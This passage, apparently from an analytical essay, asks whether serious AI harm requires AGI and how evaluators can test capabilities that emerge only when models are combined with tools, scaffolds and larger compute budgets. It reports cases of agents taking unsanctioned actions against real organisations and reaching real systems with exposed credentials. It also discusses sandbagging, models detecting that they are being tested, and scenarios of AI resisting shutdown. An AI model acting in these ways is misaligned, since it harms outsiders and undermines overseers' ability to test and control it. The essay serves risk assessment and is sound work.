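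Some of this gap may come from the 80% standard. If a quarter of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible or too vague for anyone to finish, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 75%. Naam lists this objection himself, but his main point is still reasonable, because benchmark tasks have to be tidy enough for a program to score and most work isn't. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

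### Does faster research mean new ideas?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where it's clear what counts as success. Looking for a missing idea is among the least well-specified kinds of research, so a doubling on METR's tasks doesn't imply a doubling in that search.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and running experiments and five for deciding what to try. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks. If they make that work a thousand times faster, the project still takes slightly more than five. Unless AI also helps decide what to try, the project can't go more than twice as fast.

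But faster experiments can also help with the search by letting a team test more ideas. If one new idea in 50 works and a team tests two a week, it will wait 25 weeks on average for a success. At ten tests a week, the average wait falls to five weeks, even if the ideas are no better. This works as long as the team has plenty of ideas and each test takes few resources.

The resources needed for testing may become the limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what would have to happen for AI progress to keep accelerating once AI does all the research. Better AI has to provide more research labor, that labor has to produce more progress without a matching increase in computers, and the progress has to lead to better AI. He thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for the first step a lot and for the second step less. A doubling without extra computing power rules out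 the view that a shortage of computers already cancels the benefit of extra labor, but it doesn't rule out a shortage later. Some algorithms may also show their value only at very large scale, and a team can't test many of those in a week.

Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that this would set off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop of accelerating progress that ends in superintelligence. Even without one, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times faster.

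Checking results takes time too. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A proof assistant can catch mistakes like that, but to check a new idea about how to build AI, someone has to run experiments and interpret them.

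The direct evidence about ideas is mixed. In Epoch's tests, models tended to reuse existing ideas and fell far short of human researchers at inventing a training method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Here "led" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt with a person supervising, and Claude produced some of the ratings.

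The most suggestive evidence comes from OpenAI's interviews, though these are only a few researchers' recollections. The researchers complained about their agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

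These ideas also went into improving language models, which is different from finding a replacement for them. Alexander thinks large companies will have little reason to look for a replacement while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, though he gives no evidence that a few months would be enough. LeCun, Sutton and Chollet are already looking for a replacement, and their companies can use the same agents to write code and run experiments. Nobody has published a measurement of how much faster that makes them. Alexander's three years would become eighteen months if agents doubled the speed of the search, but would stay the same if agents mainly helped companies improve the models they already have.

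## Does serious harm have to wait for AGI?

The arrival date of a missing component matters most if AI can't do serious harm without it. The third step of the popular argument is the assumption that serious harm requires AGI. Marcus accepts the first step, that language models can't reach AGI by themselves, but rejects the third.

In a 2023 essay, Gary Marcus worried about "MAI risk" (Mediocre AI risk), which comes from systems that are unreliable but widely used and connected to the outside world. His examples were GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He argued that language models had done little damage as laboratory curiosities, but now criminals knew about them and companies were giving them access to other software. The startup Adept had just raised $350 million to do this. In his worst case, terrorists use language models to spread propaganda, and the result is a nuclear war or the deliberate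 release of a pathogen. He said nobody knew how likely this was, only that "it's not 0%".

Marcus argued that intelligence isn't the main factor in how dangerous an AI system is, pointing out that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Restricting access, the easy remedy his example suggests, works only if the system can't get access by itself, so ability and access are less separate than he makes them sound.

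Marcus's later statements mostly agree with the essay. In December 2025 he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, not AGI itself, and said "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. For example, telling them not to harm people doesn't reliably stop them from doing it. His emphasis had shifted from the risk of criminals misusing the models to the risk of the models violating their instructions, though he had raised both in 2023.

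The third step is plainly false if "serious harm" means fraud on a huge scale, but much harder to refute if it means human extinction.

### AGI and narrower dangers

Marcus was also one of more than thirty researchers who wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, knowledge, memory and vision, with each ability worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers learning from recent experience and keeping what was learned.

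The paper then lists other kinds of AI, some of which could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. "Self-Sustaining AI" could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. OpenAI also sorts dangers by type, with a separate capability threshold for biology.

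These are definitions, not evidence, and the paper doesn't argue in detail that any of the dangerous kinds of AI will come before AGI. But its scores show why one might. Some harm might need only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 scored 36 of the 40 points for those four abilities, or 90%, although its total was only 57%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the total score because an average can hide the complete absence of an ability. An AI with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example themselves and recommend reporting the whole profile. The profile is useful for assessing risk too, but the objection doesn't show that a low-scoring system is safer. A missing ability prevents a harm only if the harm needs that ability and nothing else can substitute for it.

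Developers often find a substitute for a missing ability. For instance, they make up for poor long-term memory by giving a model a huge amount of text to work with at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The workarounds may still be good enough for an attack that takes less than a day.

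### Breaking into a hardened network

The best evidence that a dangerous ability can come before AGI is from computer security. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing. The institute's earlier test networks had a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one didn't. Without human help, the models had to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research. The results below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

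| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would do the same about one time in 20. But the improvement was fast. Before April, no model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

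*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was responding to the attack, whereas a real company's security team would have had hours to notice it. One common defense was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

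Other conditions may have made the test harder than real life. Zero Energy had no forgotten old systems to exploit and no employees to trick. AISI also thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network, at least under these conditions, even though it performed well below the level of an employee in Epoch's tests. This kind of break-in therefore doesn't require AGI. Zero Energy didn't test an attack on a defended power grid, which might be much harder.

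A simulated break-in also harms nobody, so real attacks matter more as evidence. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses were new, and the tools did not give a typical attacker new capabilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, partly because capable open models are easy to get. This is close to what Marcus had in mind, though the agency's description includes no figures and most cyberattacks are far from catastrophes. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change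 in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### A novice and a model

In biology, the worry is often about a novice working with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial that tested this pairing directly. Researchers randomly assigned novices to two groups, one with access to language models and the other with only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempted the same five laboratory tasks. The researchers registered their plan before the participants began, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

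The models didn't give the novices a clear advantage. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get only from practice and can't easily put into words. If so, advice from any source would have the same limit, and even a perfect adviser might not enable a beginner to succeed.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models also often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025, so this part of the barrier has been shrinking. Better advice may still not be enough to help novices, and testing that would require another trial with current models.

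In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to security. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with language models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

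But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the best out of them, and a more skillful user might. Together, the two studies suggest that models can supply much of the knowledge a novice lacks, while the physical work remains a real obstacle. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reassurance comes from the difficulty of laboratory work and from bad advice, not from the models' distance from AGI.

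### Harms that may need more

Some harms may well have to wait for broader abilities. To take control away from people for good, a system has to keep succeeding while they look for ways to stop it, whereas a break-in has to succeed only once. If people have a 5% chance of regaining control each week, the system has about a 7% chance of lasting a year. For even odds of lasting that long, it would have to reduce their weekly chance to about 1.3%.

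People would also keep changing their methods, so a system that couldn't learn from new situations would probably become less effective over time. Chollet and Sutton think language models can't learn this way. If they are right, that could be a reason to worry less about this harm, at least from language models. It would be a weaker reason if the system had human helpers, or if people depended on it so heavily that they hesitated to turn it off.

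Despite his doubts about language models, Byrnes wrote in a 2023 comment under his essay that he had recently begun to wonder whether they might be powerful enough to overthrow humanity. He didn't expect this to happen, but he wasn't confident enough to discourage others from preparing for it.

Agents have already escaped control for short periods. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized attack during that incident. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents show that an agent can act against outsiders without permission long before it is an AGI.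 They are much weaker evidence that an agent could resist a determined effort to shut it down.

### What slows AI down, and whom

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, shift attention from what AI can do to what happens when people use it. They chart views about AI by how seriously someone takes its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Their own view ranks high on both. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will do more to determine how quickly AI transforms society. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

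They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended work. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is some comfort to anyone who thinks AI must automate all of AI research before it becomes dangerous. But it is easy to check whether a break-in succeeded, so break-ins are among the tasks at which AI is improving fastest.

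Obstacles don't slow everyone equally, either. A drug company has to wait for regulators, while a criminal doesn't. In computer security, much of the delay is on the defenders' side. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the growing danger on flaws that organizations had "tolerated for far too long". In biology, the physical work slows attackers too. So slow organizations are a reason to expect AI's benefits to arrive gradually, but not a general reason to expect its harms to do so.

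Even with these obstacles, Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defense, with more attention to society's ability to withstand attacks and recover, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That work would be useful whether or not language models ever become AGI.

The table below shows what each kind of harm seems to need. The last column is a judgment, and "AGI" in that column includes a combined system that reaches that level. The last row uses Hendrycks and colleagues' term "Replacement AI" for AI that would do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

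| Harm | Main abilities and conditions it needs | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from unreliable systems in wide use | Enough skill for people to rely on them, and access to something important | No |
| Large-scale fraud | Convincing writing and a way to reach many victims | No |
| A break-in at a company | Programming, security research and many hours of work toward one goal | No, though active defenders could make it much harder |
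| An attack on critical infrastructure | The same, plus knowledge of specialized equipment and a way past its defenders | Probably not, but Zero Energy didn't test this |
| A pandemic caused by a novice with a model | Accurate advice, laboratory skill, materials and equipment | Probably not, but the physical work is a serious obstacle |
| A short loss of control over an agent | Access to outside systems and the ability to act without permission | No, it has already happened |
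| A lasting loss of human control | Gaining resources, adapting to new situations and resisting shutdown for years | Possibly, and experts disagree |
| The replacement of nearly all human work | Almost every cognitive skill, plus capable robots | Yes, almost by definition |

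## How to test for capability that appears only in combination

Even if a kind of harm doesn't require AGI, evaluators still need to find out whether a particular system can cause it. They usually start by testing the model alone, which reveals less about the whole system than people tend to assume.

A part's score sets a floor for the system, since whoever runs the system can usually ignore the other parts. It doesn't set a ceiling. For that, evaluators have to find a step in the harm that nothing available can do well. Suppose an attack has three stages, and even with the best help anyone can find, the second stage works only 1% of the time. Then a single attempt succeeds at most 1% of the time, however good the attacker is at the other stages. (That isn't much comfort if attempts are cheap, because a hundred independent attempts could give up to a 63% chance of at least one success.)

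A test can limit the estimated risk of the whole system if it covers a necessary step and gives the model every part that might help with that step, but testing the model alone usually isn't enough.

### The disciplined form of "it cannot"

Companies in some dangerous industries write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For an AI system, the simplest kind is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer argues that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

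People who say that language models can't be dangerous because they can't reach AGI are making a loose version of this argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how much more a careful version needs. Their template covers cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this into narrower claims until a test can support each one:

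- A risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
- Proxy tasks stand in for the real attack. These are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the system has to find a string of text hidden in a computer.
- A threshold says how well is too well. Here, the AI must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
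- An evaluation set-up says who or what attempts the tasks, such as an agent by itself or a person using a chatbot.

The template also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. One is that evaluators may have a commercial incentive to pick tasks the system does badly on. Another is that skills can interact, so adding up separate scores may miss what the system can do in the real world.

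Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest attacks first, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is risky because AI systems can excel at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, a pattern the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as "jagged" capabilities. A model might fail an easy attack because it lacks one tool, then manage a harder attack that doesn't need that tool.

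The template also treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues think probabilities might be better. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

For capability that appears only in combination, an assessment could go like this:

1. Name the harm and the abilities it needs.
2. List the parts that exist or that someone may add during the model's life, and who could add them.
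3. Test the strongest combinations the evaluators can afford.
4. Remove parts one at a time.
5. Estimate the gains that may come later.
6. Set a margin.
7. Decide in advance what will trigger a new test.

### From the harm to the parts

An attacker breaking into a company's computers has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, move from one machine to the next, and keep track of everything for hours. Components that might help an AI agent do this include a command line, a scanner for known flaws, a memory that summarizes earlier work, a second model that checks the first, and a person who steps in when the agent gets stuck.

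Many people could add components to a model. METR (2024) points out that later improvements might come from the developer or from "malicious or reckless external actors", especially if somebody steals the model's weights. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed add-ons such as web browsing and found that the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

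What people can add depends on their access. A customer who reaches a model over the internet can build a scaffold and pay for more computing time. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards. A developer can switch off a model it hosts but can't recall one that people have downloaded, so the list for a downloadable model has to cover additions people might make much further in the future.

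*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) criticizes pre-release safety testing for concentrating on isolated models and a single answer format. It recommends testing all the arrangements that developers and their customers intend to use. That would be a big improvement, but evaluators also have to consider arrangements that no legitimate customer wants, because criminals won't disclose what they plan to use. People can also misuse several models together even when each seemed safe by itself, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that defenses against such attacks are limited.

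### Measuring what a combination adds

Suppose evaluators test an agent on simulated break-ins with two possible add-ons, a scanner (A) and a memory (B), and get these made-up scores:

| Add-ons | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| A only | 15 |
| B only | 12 |
| A and B | 60 |

By itself, the scanner adds 5 points and the memory adds 2. Anyone who added these gains together would predict a score of 17 with both. The real score is 60, so the prediction is 43 points too low. That difference is the interaction. If f is the score, then

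interaction = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) = 60 − 15 − 12 + 10 = 43.

Without the memory, the agent may lose track of the scanner's long list of weaknesses, and it may have little worth storing in the memory until the scanner finds something. Each add-on would then look nearly useless when tested separately.

The interaction can also be negative. If A and B are two search tools that do the same job, the system might score 10 with neither, 40 with either one and 42 with both, for an interaction of −28. Removing either tool lowers the score by only 2 points, so testing by removing one part at a time can wrongly suggest that neither matters, even though removing both lowers the score by 32. Evaluators who find that a part makes little difference should check whether another part does the same job.

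In the first example, removing the scanner lowers the score by 48 points and removing the memory lowers it by 45. These drops add up to 93, although the two parts together raised the score by only 50. There is no unique way to divide those 50 points between them. The ablation does show that removing either part would stop most of the attacks, which may be more useful for a defender to know.

Adding parts to a system one at a time has similar problems. Davidson and colleagues reproduce results for AlphaCode, a programming system whose developers made six changes in turn. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six changes lowered the score slightly when they were added. Developers who dropped every change that lowered the score might lose one that would have helped when combined with a later one.

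The size of an interaction also depends on whether gains are added or multiplied. Suppose a task has two independent hurdles, and a system has a 10% chance of clearing each. Add-on A raises the chance for the first hurdle to 50%, and B does the same for the second. The system then succeeds 1% of the time with neither add-on, 5% with either one and 25% with both. The formula gives an interaction of 16 points, even though each add-on works just as well without the other. Each add-on makes success five times as likely, so multiplying the two gains would have predicted the 25%. Evaluators can therefore foresee some interactions if they know which hurdles a task has and test each one separately.

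The interaction is also uncertain because the formula combines four uncertain scores. If each score in the first example came from 100 separate tasks, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 15 points either way. An interaction of 43 would be well outside that margin, but one of 10 could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing what to test

Ten add-ons can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the bare model with none. If testing each combination takes five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt costs $10, then one combination costs $5,000 to test and all of them cost about $5.1 million. Testing only the bare model, the ten single add-ons and the 45 pairs would cost $280,000, but it could miss a capability that needs three add-ons at once.

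It makes more sense to start by testing the system with every add-on switched on, then remove each add-on in turn. This takes only 11 set-ups, or $55,000. The test of the full system would set a ceiling for all 1,024 subsets if add-ons never interfered with one another, but they did for AutoGPT and for the teams of agents in the planning game, so evaluators should also test a few simpler systems.

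Records of failed runs are probably the best guide to which combinations to test. For example, memory is worth adding if an agent keeps finding weaknesses and then forgetting them, but it won't help an agent that never finds any. Evaluators can also prioritize components that attackers already use or could get cheaply.

Scaffolds deserve particular attention because the same model can score very differently with different ones. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, the test on which AutoGPT had done badly. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a full plan first, and the third split planning, acting and reviewing into separate roles. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points when runs spoiled by a software fault were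 left out, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structure on the harder questions. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools, which may explain some of the gap. Still, evaluators can't safely use one scaffold for every model. They also can't assume that equal effort went into every result. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others, and that METR treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds.

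Some evidence suggests that scaffolds are becoming less important. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best agents built by outsiders with the best models in a very basic scaffold on a set of software problems. The advantage of the better scaffolds peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and then narrowed. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

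Even a strong scaffold can't help if the model holds back. Some researchers worry about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but as of late 2025 it had no evidence of them doing it unprompted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have increasingly been telling tests apart from real use. Evaluators can respond by training the model on examples of good performance, which may bring out an ability it has been hiding. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that this may fail if the model would do better with some inhuman strategy than by copying people. It concludes that how well such methods work is "a messy empirical question".

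### How much computing power to allow

An agent can also do better just by working for longer. Evaluators normally limit the total number of tokens a model can read and write during an attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limits. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so most criminals could afford them.

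Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI says that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a little over 5 points per doubling. Someone who saw only the 5% result might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the task. Raising the limit takes no special skill. On simulated networks, AISI found that raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off.

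This doesn't happen everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger limits on five other tests:

| Test | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
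| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The two smallest gains mean different things. On HealthBench, the models had more than 600 times the usual limit and still hardly improved, so longer runs don't seem to help there. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual limit was already high, and the new one was less than double that. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

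Feedback also affects the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models got feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, so tests with feedback are realistic for hacking but less so for medical advice. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar divide within computer security, where a bigger budget helped agents with offensive exercises but made no meaningful difference to a defensive one.

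A newer model and a larger token budget can also interact. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 at the current frontier. Adding the separate gains from the newer model and the larger budget would predict about 5 hours and 20 minutes for the combination. On these rough figures, multiplying the gains predicts 12 hours, which is much closer to the estimated 14.

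AISI wants evaluators to report a curve of performance against budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, the last score is a lower bound on the model's capability. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget increases. Until someone learns to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, evaluators will sometimes have to report that they ran out of money while the model was still improving.

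### Estimating later gains

Some of the parts that matter won't exist on the day of the test. To compare very different improvements, Davidson and colleagues asked how much extra training each was worth. They call the answer the "compute-equivalent gain", and its calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of computing power C and measure its score.
2. Add the improvement and measure the new, higher score.
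3. Estimate the computing power C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with a web browser does as well as a browserless model trained with five times as much computing power, the gain is 5. Most of the improvements they studied scored above 5, and some above 20:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of use, compared with before |
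|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that tries many paths and learns from its failures | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

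Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own but took the scores from published papers, whose researchers may have chosen tests that favored their methods. A high figure can also mean only that extra training does little to improve scores on that particular test. The measure also fails for the combinations that matter most here. A model without tools may be unable to browse the web or run code however much training it gets, in which case there is no C′ to estimate.

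If gains of 20 and 26 multiplied, the combined gain would be 520. Davidson and colleagues doubt that improvements aimed at the same task combine so well, and suspect that each new one adds less. They couldn't check, because few studies report all four scores that the interaction formula needs, which are the scores with neither improvement, with each one alone, and with both.

In 2024, METR tested how much further work after initial training could improve agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, OpenAI's own later training raised the agents' success by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to the prompts and tools added less, and their effect wasn't statistically significant. If that were typical, outsiders would find it hard to make a well-trained model much more dangerous. But METR describes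 its efforts as modest, and the gains AISI later found from longer runs suggest that newer models leave more room for improvement.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict such gains in compute-equivalent terms. They warned that their draft contained "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work", and nobody seems to have a reliable method yet.

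### Setting a margin and deciding when to retest

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best improvements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and leaving a safety buffer, so that protective measures start at a score below what the evaluators consider dangerous.

Suppose evaluators decide that a 50% success rate on a set of attacks would be dangerous. They think attackers could soon use eight times the test's budget, which is three doublings. At 5 percentage points per doubling, that adds 15 points, and they allow another 10 for better scaffolds. Protective measures should then start when the success rate in the test reaches 25%. If a better scaffold also helps the agent make use of a longer run, the combined gain will exceed 25 points and the margin will be too small. The evaluators can reduce that uncertainty by testing the larger budget and a better scaffold together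 now, instead of estimating each effect separately.

The margin can be smaller if the developer watches how people use the model and can step in quickly. Goemans and colleagues would want evidence of that monitoring, along with written plans for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline in an emergency. They also admit that harm could come too fast for anyone to react, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable product.

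*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that lasts from the start of development until the system's retirement. For a combined system, that means deciding early which events will reopen the safety case. A new version of the model is one such event. Others could be a new tool that fills a gap seen in earlier tests, theft of the weights, a real attack that assessors had judged impossible, or a jump in what similar agents can do.

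A fall in prices should also be on the list. If tokens become four times cheaper, the same money buys two more doublings, which at 5 points each use up 10 of the 15 points in the example. The system becomes more dangerous without anyone changing it. Triggers are harder to set for a loose network of agents with no owner or launch date, which is why Tomašev and colleagues proposed watching for new patterns of collaboration.

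### Two complaints about this kind of testing

Evaluators can stop testing combinations for a stated reason, for example that the strongest system the budget allows fails at a necessary step, that its performance has stopped rising with budget, and that removing or swapping parts suggests nothing better to try. Some people object that the list of combinations never ends, so a company that had to test them all would never release anything. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases, and ask how many evaluation set-ups are enough. That question has no general answer, but when evaluators state why they stopped, people who disagree can name a combination they missed, and somebody can test it. The conclusion applies only to the listed parts and the period the margin covers, so it is a much narrower claim than "language models can't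 do this".

The other complaint is that cautious testing exaggerates the danger. Evaluators switch off safeguards, pay for long runs, tell the model when it has succeeded and report the best of many combinations. Cautious assumptions also compound, so if each of four doubles the estimated risk, the final figure is 16 times too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says, much as Naam does, that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

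These criticisms are fair, and evaluators can address them. They can retest the winning combination on fresh tasks, since part of its lead may have been luck. They can publish a best estimate next to the cautious one. They can also report the average cost of a success, as the security company Irregular suggests in its work with AISI. A cost of $1,000 per success would deter some attackers but not others. A system that succeeds only with a budget of $1 million may still worry a government, but most individuals could not afford that.

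### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without specifying where and how people will use it. A phishing email, for instance, may be an ordinary message asking someone to click on a link, while the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. To refuse to write such emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

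They therefore think most defenses against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They think testing should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. It can't settle whether somebody could misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". They want outsiders to lead the testing, since a developer has little reason to build the most powerful attack system it can and then admit that its product makes the attack possible.

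This supports testing combinations, because a model's refusals and unaided scores are weak evidence of what somebody can do with it. But it also limits what the tests can achieve, since a laboratory can connect a model to a scanner and a memory but can't reproduce every company's security team or how long every criminal will keep trying. Narayanan and Kapoor also want risk assessments to count only the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. By that standard, a combination that scores 60 may matter little if attackers already have one that scores 58.

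One dissenting reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it, so people have to decide case by case. The Zero Energy results support this, since GPT-6 Astra broke in where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. François and colleagues place more emphasis on the system, describing safety as at least as much a property of the system as of the model.

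Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms like phishing, where the model's contribution looks harmless and almost any model can make it. It is weaker where few models are good enough. If only two models can break into a hardened network, restricting access to them could prevent a lot of attacks, at least until others catch up. Evaluators can tell which case applies by swapping the model while keeping the scaffold, tools and budget the same. If the attack works just as well with a model that anyone can download, restricting the new one will achieve very little.

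## What laws and company policies say about combined systems

When one company builds a whole system, it is the obvious choice to run these tests, but many systems have no such company. One firm trains the model, another writes the agent software, a third supplies the tools, and a customer may be the first to connect them.

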